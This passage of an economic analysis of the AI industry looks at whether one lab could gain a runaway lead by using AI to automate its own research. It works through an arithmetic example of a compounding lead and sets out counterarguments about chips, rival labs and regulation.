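Microsoft and Google are therefore a serious obstacle to both independent labs and new application companies. Cursor at least competed in a market where neither had a product that programmers found indispensable. A start-up whose product writes emails or summarises meetings has to persuade people to pay for something their office software already does.

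### AI that improves AI

These moves into products matter less if one lab gets so far ahead that nobody else has a comparable model, as some people at OpenAI expect their company to do. A lab would most likely get that far ahead by using AI to do AI research, because each model would then help build a better one sooner. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. It also estimated, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

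A small lead could grow very quickly under these conditions. Suppose one lab needs 12 months for a normal year's worth of progress, 6 months for the next, then 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. It completes five years' worth in about 23 months. A rival follows the same path three months later. In the first year, the rival is a quarter of a year's progress behind. When the leader completes its fifth year's worth, the rival has completed only two and three-quarters, so the three-month delay has become a gap of more than two years' progress. Customers with difficult work would then have only one supplier, and the Bertrand paradox would no longer apply.

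The leader could also enter many application markets at once. In the battery industry, a company that wanted to make both cells and cars had to build both kinds of factory. A lab whose AI can do most office work could add a legal or accounting product without hiring thousands of specialists, though customers would still need to trust it.

One weakness of this argument is that labs also have to test their ideas, which takes chips and time. If a lab's AI produces a hundred times as many ideas but the lab has only twice as many chips, progress may not speed up much, and chip makers will get a larger share of the gain. Anthropic's code figures do not show how much faster its models are improving, because writing code may not be what limits the research.

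Rivals can automate their research too. OpenAI and Google have similar models, and anyone who pays, including a competitor's employees, can use the models that labs sell to help with research. A lab could keep its best model to itself, but it would give up sales that it needs to fund its next training run. Researchers would still change jobs, and rivals could learn from the answers of any model that the lab did sell. Narayanan and Kapur consider a sudden, lasting lead highly implausible and point out that many investors and officials are unwilling to bet on one.

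The evidence so far is inconclusive. The delay before open-weight models catch up has shown no clear trend, even as labs have handed more of their research to AI. But a steady delay does not rule out a runaway lead, because in the example the rival stays exactly three months behind while the gap in ability grows. A better sign of such a lead would be a growing gap in ability between models compared on the same day, using tests hard enough to separate them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both stayed near the front in 2026, which suggests that neither has yet turned AI research into an advantage the other cannot match.

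Even a runaway lead would not guarantee a profit. Self-improving AI might make models much cheaper to develop and run, but Peterson notes that the financial result would still depend on costs, competition and what customers pay. A government might also refuse to let one company control such a system, and could limit its prices as governments did with electricity suppliers. If a single lab did win, the others would probably lose most of their value, so investors with shares in several labs would need the winner's profits to cover their losses on the rest.
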